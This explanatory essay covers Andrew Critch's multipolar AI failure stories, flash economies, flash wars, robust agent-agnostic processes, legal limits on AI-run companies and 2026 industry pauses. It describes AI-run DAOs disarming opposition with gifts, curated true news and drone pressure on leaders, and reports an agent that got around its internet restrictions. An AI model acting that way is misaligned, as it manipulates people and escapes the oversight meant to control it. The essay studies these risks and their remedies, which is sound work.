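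Wyoming has moved in the other direction. In 2021 it created a special type of LLC for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which software may manage wholly or partly. Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) required each DAO to have at least one member when it was formed. Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) added that a DAO must dissolve if all its members withdraw or if no natural person controls it any longer. Any interested party can ask a court to enforce the dissolution requirement. The DAO's software must also allow updates, so that members can change its rules. Wyoming Statutes' *§ 17-31-114* (2026) still requires human control.

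Wyoming's rule would stop Bayern's method for a company registered as a DAO. It would not apply to an ordinary LLC in another state, and a DAO could comply by having a single human controller who rarely checked what the software did.

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood (the ability to hold rights and duties), and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed its bill in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

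These laws appear to rule out Bayern's result, but they don't, because in his method the legal person is the company and not the program. AI Frontiers notes that the four laws leave open whether something that isn't a person may run a corporation. The rules compare like this:

| Law | Main rule | Company run only by software |
|---|---|---|
| Model LLC law used by over twenty states | Dissolves after 90 days without members, unless the operating agreement differs | Possible, on Bayern's reading |
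| New York LLC law | 180 days, or another period in the operating agreement | Possible, on Bayern's reading |
| Wyoming DAO law | Dissolves without a natural person in control | Not possible |
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee | AI can't be a legal person | Not addressed |

Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office. A ban on AI executives would be more relevant to the production web, though a company could get around it by giving a person the title and letting software make the decisions.

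Liability is less settled. AI Frontiers argues that denying AI any legal status could make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous agent does, since no particular person may have been at fault. If a court could fine the agent itself or cut off its computing power, the agent might have a reason to obey the law. But AI Frontiers acknowledges that legal status could also help a dangerous system accumulate wealth. Whether or not AI has legal status, a government would need more than legal powers to stop the production web, because a company's factories could keep running after the company was legally dissolved.

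### Whether powerful governments would step in

Carl Shulman thought governments would use force long before companies caused human extinction. In the comments on Critch's 2021 post, he pointed out that a few countries dominate the world economy. He put the output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, China's at more than $14 trillion and the world's at more than $130 trillion. Those figures give these countries about 40% of the total, but the world figure seems to be adjusted for local prices and the others aren't, so their share at market exchange rates was probably closer to 60%. Shulman added that AI and computing were even more concentrated.

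The main powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman argued that if AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, they would warn political leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die. Within a country, these AI advisers would help the government suppress a company that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, the main powers would be few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to accept slower growth while staying ahead of everyone else.

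This addresses several of the obstacles in story 1c. A small country that relaxed its rules to attract dangerous companies would face pressure from much stronger countries. Leaders who understood the danger early could also rebuild human-run production before shutting anything down. As an exception, Shulman said that small companies or countries might use AI to match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

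Critch asked whether Shulman was claiming that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom by giving up human control of their technology. He himself saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually reduce their control over AI, and the safety of its economic activity, until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover of the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the technology industry.

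Critch didn't explain how he arrived at these numbers, so they are better evidence of his priorities than of the size of the risk. The 10% also covers more than the production web, since cultures could race to the bottom in other ways, such as with automated weapons.

Shulman replied that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also found it plausible that a catastrophe would involve AI systems from several companies or countries. But he thought reasonably good single/single alignment would remove most of the danger, because competitive pressure is dangerous mainly when it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom.

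The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. A nuclear attack would be sudden and obvious, and nobody's income depends on one. The production web makes people richer for years, and each step toward it is small. Leaders would have to give up real benefits because of a forecast, which makes the problem more like climate change. Shulman expected them to take this forecast more seriously than climate forecasts because their own lives would soon be at stake. That depends on advisers warning them early, while a shutdown is still tolerable, and on leaders believing the warning.

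### How AI developers and governments acted in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether competitors can hold back, but they involved companies that develop AI and are still run by people. Executives could order a halt, and nobody's food supply depended on the work they stopped.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safety measures. In February 2026, the news outlet Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Critch predicted, because the company made its caution depend on what its rivals were doing.

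Later in the year, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI both stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

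OpenAI's pauses show that companies in a fierce race can stop, even when stopping hurts them. But those pauses followed visible incidents with OpenAI's own systems, and in the slow production web stories, no single incident alarms everyone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then asked for the kind of agreement that the boards in Critch's account never reach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, as the newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). The two companies have therefore agreed to admit outside evaluators, but they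 have not agreed on the pace of progress.

Governments have been more cautious about using their power than Shulman's argument suggests. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

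A few days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two powers with the most influence over AI are at least talking, as Shulman would expect, and they plan to meet again by November. The channel could help them contain a sudden accident, but it would be less useful against a gradual loss of control, in which neither side might ever have an incident to report.

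## Flash economies and flash wars, the fast versions of the story

In the slow stories, governments have years to act. Critch also wrote fast versions, in which an economy escapes human control in little more than a year, or a war kills everyone before anyone can call it off. Software makes more of the decisions in these versions, so he thought computer scientists could describe them more exactly. He suggested that some researchers might find it easiest to start with the fast stories and then ask what changes if people carry out some of the steps more slowly.

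### From a new currency to factories that copy themselves

In story 1d of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, GasCoin. It gives away bargaining software that developers can use to build DAOs. The DAOs search the web for profitable deals that companies could make, arrange them by email, and take a cut in GasCoin through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Critch calls the result a flash economy. It develops on this schedule:

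| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart releases GasCoin and the bargaining software |
| Day 30 | Five DAOs are running |
| Day 60 | Dozens of DAOs are running |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can model human institutions very reliably, including the stock market, and work out private information |
| Day 150 | DAOs have deals with almost every major company |
| By month 6 | Work begins on mines and well-defended industrial sites |
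| Months 6–12 | A DAO that grew rich on the stock market buys control of real estate companies, then gives away houses and food |
| Year 2 | Three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories |

The three DAOs avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each then fortifies its sector in case of a later war. As in the slow stories, people run out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

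Kosoy's complaint that the AI systems are simply misaligned is harder to answer here than in the slow stories. Critch could attribute an AI manager's behavior to its board's order to hurry, but he describes no boards for the DAOs, so it is hard to say whose wishes a DAO is carrying out. At the start of year two, for example, one persuades all nuclear-armed countries to give up their weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them.

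### How gifts and true news prevent opposition

People could probably stop the DAOs in the first few months, before the DAOs control any industry, but few see a reason to. Some DAOs run anonymous news sites that publish true information about companies. The companies can't refute the reports, and readers don't know who chose them. Each leak slightly changes a company's position and makes it more willing to deal with a DAO. Later, almost everyone sees news that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good.

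Free housing would normally anger homeowners, who lose money when home prices fall, so the DAOs give many of them cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. Carpenters who lose their jobs to robots get generous severance pay. Other DAOs subsidize the project because doing so improves their reputations too. Some religious leaders call the events a miracle. Officials who worry about the DAOs respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the DAOs appear to be doing good.

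The story's weak point is that some people do notice early, including well-connected executives and government surveillance agencies. An intelligence agency doesn't need public support to investigate unknown software that is paying for fortified mines, yet Critch simply assumes that no agency organizes a response in time.

### Checking the numbers

Critch's housing figures mostly work. With the help of robots, ten carpenters build a house in six hours, so 100,000 carpenters, each working one six-hour shift a day, can build 10,000 houses a day. He says this roughly matches the world's previous rate of urban construction, but that estimate is probably too low. Building 10,000 houses a day comes to about 3.7 million a year, and the United States alone, with about 4% of the world's population, completes around 1.5 million homes a year.

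By the end of the first year, robots have raised the rate to 100,000 houses a day. Critch says this is enough to house about a billion people within their children's lifetimes. With four people to a house, housing that many would take about seven years. The earlier rate would take 68 years, which fits his description better.

The factories are much less plausible. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more every day, so it must work on more than one at once. If the old factories keep running, the total number grows sixfold each day.

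To see what this requires, suppose each factory contains 10,000 tonnes of steel and covers one hectare. These sizes are invented, but the other figures in this example are real, though rounded. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes about 20 gigajoules of energy. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year and uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts.

| Day | Factories | What they would need |
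|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 90 terawatts to make steel for the next day's factories, more than four times the world's energy use |
| 7 | 279,936 | 2.8 billion tonnes of steel in total, about a year and a half of world production |
| 13 | 13 billion | 131 million square kilometers, almost nine-tenths of the Earth's land |

Energy would run short first. Sunlight delivers about 2 megawatts to a hectare on average, so a factory that relied on the sunlight falling on its own site would need three years to collect enough energy for one copy, even if it wasted none. Transport would also be a problem. Five copies a day weigh 50,000 tonnes, so at 25 tonnes per truck, a truck would have to arrive at each factory every 43 seconds. Once a region was full, only the factories at its edge would have room to build, and growth would slow further.

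These limits rule out growth within days but may still allow it within years. A factory of only 100 tonnes whose solar panels capture a fifth of the sunlight could collect the energy for a copy in about two months. If nothing else slowed them down, such factories would cover the land in five or six years. One commenter mentioned an economic model by Robin Hanson in which machines do human work and the economy doubles every 18 months. At that rate, covering the land would take about 50 years. Critch takes no position on how fast the story could happen.

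### Wallets, payment systems and AI-run DAOs

The financial tools in story 1d already exist in simple forms. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets a program pay for an online service in digital currency without opening an account. An AI agent with its own digital wallet can use it to buy data or computing power. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, keeps users more involved by having them sign a digital record of what the agent may buy.

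DAOs run by AI are mostly experiments. One DAO, ai16z, started in October 2024, and its investors put money into a fund that an AI agent was supposed to manage. People founded it, and a DAO registered in Wyoming must still have a human in control.

A wallet lets an agent complete a purchase, but doesn't enable it to judge whether the purchase is wise. By day 90, the DAOs in the story can predict how companies and markets will react, and everything that follows depends on this ability. Payment systems provide neither this ability nor robots that can build mines.

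### Why a human operator may not prevent a flash war

In Flash War, two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, each system automatically retaliates against an apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One country's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, a team of people in each country monitors its system's reports, with public instructions to retaliate if the system detects an attack. One system misinforms one of the teams, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

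A human operator makes a difference only if they might reject the machine's report. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. Over 50 years, the chance of war would be:

| Who responds to the alarm | Chance of war over 50 years |
|---|---|
| An automatic system | 39.5% |
| Operators who obey 99% of the time | 39.2% |
| Operators who reject nine out of ten false alarms | 4.9% |

Skeptical operators would make both countries much safer from false alarms. But a country that wants its threat to be credible has a reason to choose obedient operators and to let its enemy know that they will obey.

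In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, rejected a false alarm of a nuclear attack. Luisa Rodriguez recounts the case in introducing her interview with Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. A Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required Petrov to report this to his superiors, which would almost certainly have led to retaliation. He didn't, because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He could make that judgment because he knew something about nuclear strategy that was not in the system's report.

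Future officers may have less opportunity to do the same. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that commanders under time pressure may increasingly defer to AI. It argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless all sides have a way to halt it. AI will probably also become part of nuclear command systems over the next decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 such systems, and many other systems feed information into them, so a false alarm could start in a system that nobody thinks of as nuclear.

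Countries still have good reasons to avoid version 1a. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and submarines can retaliate even after a successful first strike. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for confirmation, so automatic retaliation would add a lot of danger for little benefit.

### Accidents and the practice of deterrence

Critch accepts that people could call these wars accidents, and that more reliable detection would make them less likely. But a false alarm leads to war only because both countries already deter threats with threats. Versions 1a and 1b share this practice, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. Critch cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who call dangers that come from the relationship between parties "structural risk". Here the countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate.

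Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms, while diplomats can reduce the chance that a false alarm leads to war. Critch considers the two approaches complementary. In the example above, halving either number would roughly halve the risk. However, Critch doesn't discuss that deterrence may also prevent deliberate attacks. Countries that gave up their threats without replacing them might make accidental wars less likely but deliberate ones more likely. An agreement to confirm an attack before retaliating would avoid this problem, because both sides could keep their weapons.

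Critch expects slow wars to be less likely to cause extinction, since they leave more time for someone to make peace. But he thinks two countries could reluctantly keep building robots to kill each other's citizens until nobody was left.

### Whether leaders would delegate a war to AI

Shulman thought AI advisers that served their governments well would warn them of a catastrophe. In the comments on the 2021 post, another reader replied with a version of Flash War in which neither the leaders nor the AI systems mean to take a huge risk:

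1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are very good at making them.
2. The systems commit themselves to retaliate at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about this and sincerely argue that it is the best strategy.
3. Something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that the AI systems still offer their best chance.
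4. The systems keep fighting until humanity is extinct or civilization has collapsed beyond recovery.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need to, or would, irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. If AI was powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining could still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but the AI should have warned its leaders how likely that was.

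The other reader was less sure. Leaders who saw AI outperform people in many fields might wrongly assume it was just as good at war. Competition could push them to use it before testing it properly, and military bureaucracies have been overconfident before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might be afraid to during a fast war. The reader added that leaders might recognize the systems' weaknesses only if researchers studying cooperation between AI systems had already developed good tests.

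Nuclear war is also unusually hard to forecast. Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against the actual weather, but nobody has a comparable record of nuclear wars. An AI system could be excellent at predicting supply problems or troop movements and still be badly wrong about whether a threat would make the enemy back down. Leaders would have little evidence for judging whether that prediction was reliable.

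### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems have already caused a sudden collapse that none of their owners wanted. On 6 May 2010, US stock prices fell sharply within minutes and then mostly recovered. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and stocks. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-minis, 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When fast traders bought contracts and resold them to each other, volume rose and the program sold faster.

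By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied all E-mini trading accounts on that day and the three days before. The most active group, the high-frequency traders, followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. Their trading pattern had been harmless on the earlier days, and it didn't have to change for the market to collapse. The program's role is disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that execute immediately, but other researchers found that half its orders did.

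An automatic rule stopped the fall in E-minis. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software detected that a chain of sell orders was about to push the price down too far and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. Trading then restarted with the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, and the price stabilized and soon began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program was still selling at 2:50. The market therefore recovered without anyone removing the supposed cause.

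The pause didn't protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. By 3:08, most prices had returned to normal. The regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In 2012, the SEC approved a plan to pause trading in any listed stock whose price moved too fast, along with changes to the rules for pausing the whole market (Nazareth, 2012, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*).

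The pause worked because all E-mini trading happened on one exchange, whose rules applied to everyone. Two hostile countries share no such institution, and nobody can undo a nuclear strike the way stock exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades. A flash economy would be easier to interrupt, since mines and factories take time to build and governments could suspend the work for months. They would need a rule requiring them to do this while the DAOs were still giving away houses.

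## What a robust agent-agnostic process is

Different versions of Critch's story unfold at very different speeds, with managers, engineers, banks or DAOs taking the decisive steps, but he thinks one kind of process drives them all. He introduces it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. He calls the process robust because, if something distracts one person, the rest keep walking and the straggler tries to rejoin them. He also calls it agent-agnostic because it matters little who fills which role. The people at the front choose the route and those at the back mostly follow, but they can change places along the way and the group still arrives.

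A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. Relay runners could swap legs with little effect on their time, but a single dropped baton loses the race. A company with a brilliant founder may recover from a fire or the loss of its biggest customer but still collapse when the founder leaves. Critch claims only that the roles are "somewhat agnostic". That seems right even for the walkers, who could get lost if the only person who knew the way went home.

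Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained the term in a comment (as tkgilbert). He applies "agent-agnostic" to settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. To understand a failure, he would first ask whether the market has monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators, and only then what any one firm did. He also speaks of "path-dependent" behavior, in which early events shape later ones. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with a process that reaches the same result by any route if a market's history determines its structure, for instance through a merger that creates a monopoly, while which firms are involved makes little difference.

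Critch argues that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one walker away from the restaurant, because a walker separated from the others will want to rejoin them, and the group's agreement may be fragile. He suspects that, similarly, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the structure of society.

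The comparison makes redirecting everyone look easier than it is. Thousands of companies in rival countries can't change their plans as quickly as a few friends can, and Critch's account of the boards depends on their failure to agree. Redirecting everyone is easier only if someone, such as a legislature, can reach them all.

### How competition keeps the process on course

Critch argues that if a process like this is robust, a control loop probably keeps it going. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. In the production web stories, the control loop is competitive pressure. A company that produces more slowly than its rivals loses business until it copies them or closes, and any company that takes its place faces the same pressure. Nobody has to intend the outcome or supervise it. Unlike a thermostat, competition has no target setting,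 so it keeps favoring faster production no matter how fast production already is. Critch counts people among the slower producers it removes.

This explains why he treats the differences between his stories as details. Whether companies automate management or engineering first, those that automate only one are still slower than those that automate both. Software ends up managing the money whether companies abandon human-run banks, as in 1a, or banks automate themselves, as in 1c. The same loop affects the countries that compete for companies in 1c.

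Critch thinks people can use such loops to forecast and to intervene. Such a forecast doesn't provide a date, and it fails if the pressure turns out to be weaker than it seemed. He regards preventing dangerous processes as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result, and he links it to what sociologists call fields.

### Why Critch doesn't call the process an agent

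For readers who would rather think of these processes as agents, Critch offers an informal definition. An agent *R* is a robust agent-agnostic process running on host agents *A*₁ to *A*ₙ if it meets two conditions:

1. *R*'s boundary, the line between an agent and its surroundings, cuts across the boundaries of the hosts.
2. *R* tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with one of the hosts.

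In a production web, *R* might include the purchasing software of one company and the sales software of another, but not all of either company.

Critch advises against using this definition, although he thinks it might suggest interesting research. He says that treating the processes as agents would cause more confusion than it is worth, and he warns against anthropomorphizing them. Doing so would invite readers to ask what competition wants, for example, when it doesn't want anything. The definition also leaves out agents changing roles, which is half of the concept. And it covers interference with only one host at a time, so a process could satisfy it and still stop if someone interfered with several hosts at once.

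### Two tests and an example with five firms

The restaurant example suggests two tests that don't require deciding what counts as an agent. The swap test is whether the outcome changes when agents exchange roles. The disturbance test is whether the process returns to its course after someone holds back or redirects one agent.

An invented industry shows how the tests work. Five firms, A to E, have automated 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of their work. In each round the least automated firm closes, and a newcomer replaces it by copying the most automated firm and automating another 10 percentage points, up to 100%. A's successor starts at 60% and B's at 70%. The first fully automated firm appears in round five, and by round nine all five are fully automated.

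| Change to the example | Final automation | Rounds until nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% at all five firms | 9 |
| The firms swap starting positions | 100% at all five firms | 9 |
| A stays frozen at 10% for five rounds, then competes again | 100% at all five firms | 9 |
| A stays frozen at 10% permanently | 100% at four firms, 10% at A | 8 |
| Newcomers add 5 points instead of 10 | 100% at all five firms | 14 |
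| Newcomers copy the leader but add nothing | 50% at all five firms | 4 |
| A firm closes only if it is more than 30 points behind the leader | 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100% | 6 |
| A firm closes only if it is more than 40 points behind the leader | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, as at the start | 0 |

The industry passes the swap test by construction, because the rule depends on how automated a firm is and not on which firm it is. So the example illustrates the definition but is not evidence that real markets fit it.

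It also passes the disturbance test if the disturbance is temporary. Freezing A for five rounds doesn't delay the end, because A's successor jumps from 10% to 100%. A permanent freeze saves the human jobs at A but none elsewhere. This assumes that competition closes the next firm in line instead of A. If only the least automated firm could close, and the law protected that firm, nothing would change, though real competition rarely threatens just one firm at a time.

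Weakening the rule has very uneven effects. Halving the newcomers' improvement only delays full automation, but removing it stops the industry at 50%. Letting firms survive 30 points behind the leader has fairly little effect, while letting them survive 40 points behind prevents the process from starting. The change is abrupt because the first and last firms start exactly 40 points apart, and each replacement restores that gap until the leader reaches 100%. Real industries would probably respond more smoothly, but weakening competition might still make little difference until it passes some threshold.

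The result of the swap test also depends on which outcome we measure. After four rounds, every firm in the original example is either E or descends from it through copying. Suppose E's AI manager protects people and newcomers copy that feature along with everything else. Then all five firms will protect people, but if A had started in E's position, they would all have A's priorities. The level of automation would be the same in both cases, but the consequences for people could be very different. This supports Christiano and Kosoy, who put alignment first, as long as newcomers keep copying the protective feature and it doesn't slow firms down much. If it does, a newcomer that drops it could take the lead.

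### Changing the agents or changing the competition

Critch gives two explanations for human extinction in the slow stories. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together; each played a significant part, but none was the main cause. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing. He considers the two explanations compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the human body.

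The two explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who focuses on agents would try to give every agent a strong enough preference against human marginalization and extinction. Someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch calls both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary", but says researchers still have to work out what level is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

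In the five-firm example, the agent-focused remedy is demanding because it must change every firm. Freezing four of them would still leave the fifth to automate completely, and any new firm would have to be frozen too. The task would be smaller if most companies rented their AI managers from a few developers, since changing a handful of systems could then change thousands of companies. Changing the competition instead requires an agent with the power and will to do it. Governments in the stories have the power at first but don't use it in time.

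People who agree that the market's structure is the problem can still disagree about how to fix it. Gilbert thinks disaster is most likely to come through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new legal grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. But Critch blames antitrust law for discouraging boards from agreeing to slow down. Breaking up a dominant AI firm would create more competitors, which could increase the pressure Critch wants to reduce. Legislators could avoid some of this conflict by letting competitors make safety agreements while still forbidding price fixing.

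### Processes that protect people

Critch thinks some robust agent-agnostic processes are good, and he wants AI researchers to learn from high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology for long periods without major accidents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) traces the idea of such organizations to a dispute over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied how the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid avoid accidents.

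Several of the practices they found would help an organization pass the two tests. Staff rotate between jobs and retrain repeatedly, so safety depends less on who holds a post. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Reports of near misses spread through the whole organization instead of following a fixed path, so one inattentive manager can't block them. Staff treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. This creates a control loop against complacency, since success leads to more checking. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), these organizations leave decisions to many people but keep policy and culture highly centralized, so that everyone pursues the same goals.

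The practices need time and suitable conditions, and Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it can't be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms. Staff could check every alarm before anyone acted on it, but an officer wearing a camera in an armed confrontation could not, and a board whose company closes deals in minutes would be in a similar position. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) identifies human operators as the part of a complex system that can adapt to surprises without making it less reliable, and the companies in the production web remove them.

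Good practices inside an organization also don't protect it from rivals that skip them. A careful company can lose customers to cheaper competitors and go out of business, a risk that a Navy aircraft carrier doesn't face.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments require companies that build or use AI to buy oversight from a private regulator. Governments would license these regulators and decide what results they must achieve, and the regulators would compete to develop better methods. Unlike in self-regulation, the companies wouldn't set the goals. Critch sees the proposal as an attempt to create a robust agent-agnostic process that protects society. Any licensed regulator could do the job. One that failed would lose its license, much as a slow producer loses out to competitors, and its customers would move to another regulator.

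The same market could easily favor lenient regulators, because companies choose and pay their own. Clark and Hadfield discuss the risks of capture and collusion, and cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about mixed public and private regulation. They find private certification of medical devices more encouraging. To address these risks, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, requires regulators to meet the government's targets as a condition of their license, so that they don't compete on how well they protect the public. Governments would need enough technical expertise to judge the results and make the threat of losing a license credible.

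A regulatory market thus passes the swap and disturbance tests for its private regulators but not for the government that licenses them. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market as a game, assumes a single government strong enough to make every AI company work with at least one regulator. In story 1c no government is that strong, because companies can go to countries with looser rules. Clark and Hadfield propose global regulatory markets partly for this reason, but the countries would first have to agree on them.

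### "Robust" or "resilient"

Critch asked readers whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust." One reader preferred "resilient" because, in everyday language, something robust is hard to change, while something resilient recovers after a change. The reader suggested that the outcome is robust because the process is resilient.

Sander van der Leeuw, a professor interviewed about resilience, makes a similar distinction in a passage in *Resilience*. A robust system withstands pressure without really changing its behavior, while a resilient one makes some changes and keeps going. By this standard, the production web is resilient in 1c, where differences in regulation change where the companies do business but not what happens to people. Anyone trying to stop a resilient process could mistake its changes for signs that it is weakening.

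Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, asked for a study of one such process, which would be more substantial than a new name. It would explain what causes the process, what evidence shows that it exists, and how it affects different AI disaster scenarios. Besides competitive pressure, he suggested looking at the tendency to pursue whatever is easiest to measure, such as profit, over things like understanding or well-being. He pictured these processes as a web with several places where people could intervene and no single true process behind everything.

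To test for competitive pressure, such a study could look at companies that kept people in charge after their rivals automated, and find out whether they lost business, eventually automated too, or did fine. It would also need cases where a regulator or court held back the leading company, to see how quickly another took its place.

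## How the concept compares with sociological theories of structure and agency

Sociologists have long argued about how much of what happens in a society comes from people's choices (agency) and how much from the positions they occupy (structure). A landlord, for example, may raise the rent out of greed, or because anyone with the same mortgage would have to. A company that automates because its rivals have is making a choice, but most companies in its position would do the same.

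Critch's agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations of human extinction parallel sociology's distinction between agency and structure. Sociologists have also asked when people can refuse to do what their position requires. A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a good basis for forecasts only if few people refuse, or if their refusals make no difference.

### Fields and the people in them

Critch borrowed from field theory, a branch of sociology, citing John Levi Martin's work from 2003 and a 2012 book by Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a field roughly as a social space in which "structure", rather than freedom or chance, explains how agents behave. It adds that "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs", where mechanisms are the rules under which agents deal with each other, such as contract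 law. These rules put companies under pressures that keep the process going.

Martin's version of field theory is the closest to Critch's idea. In *Field Theory and Self-Organization*, Martin (2016) describes a kind of order that arises among free and "largely interchangeable" units, which is nearly what Critch means by agent-agnostic. Martin traces field theory back to early work on magnetism, and iron filings around a magnet are an example of such order because they form the same pattern regardless of which filing is where.

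Fligstein and McAdam leave much more room for agency. Their article *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* divides the members of a field into incumbents, whom the rules favor, and challengers, who mostly conform while they wait for an opening. Fligstein and McAdam agree with Critch that a field can survive the loss of a member, but they reject theories in which people merely follow scripts. Members constantly maneuver for advantage, and some are better than others at persuading people to cooperate, an ability known in their theory as social skill.

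Social skill matters especially in a crisis, when somebody has to propose a new arrangement that others will accept. If nobody does, the field may fall apart or the old order may return. This suggests that agent-agnostic forecasts are most reliable while automation is routine, and least reliable when boards and officials realize something has gone badly wrong. Critch's stories depend on the forecasts holding at that point too.

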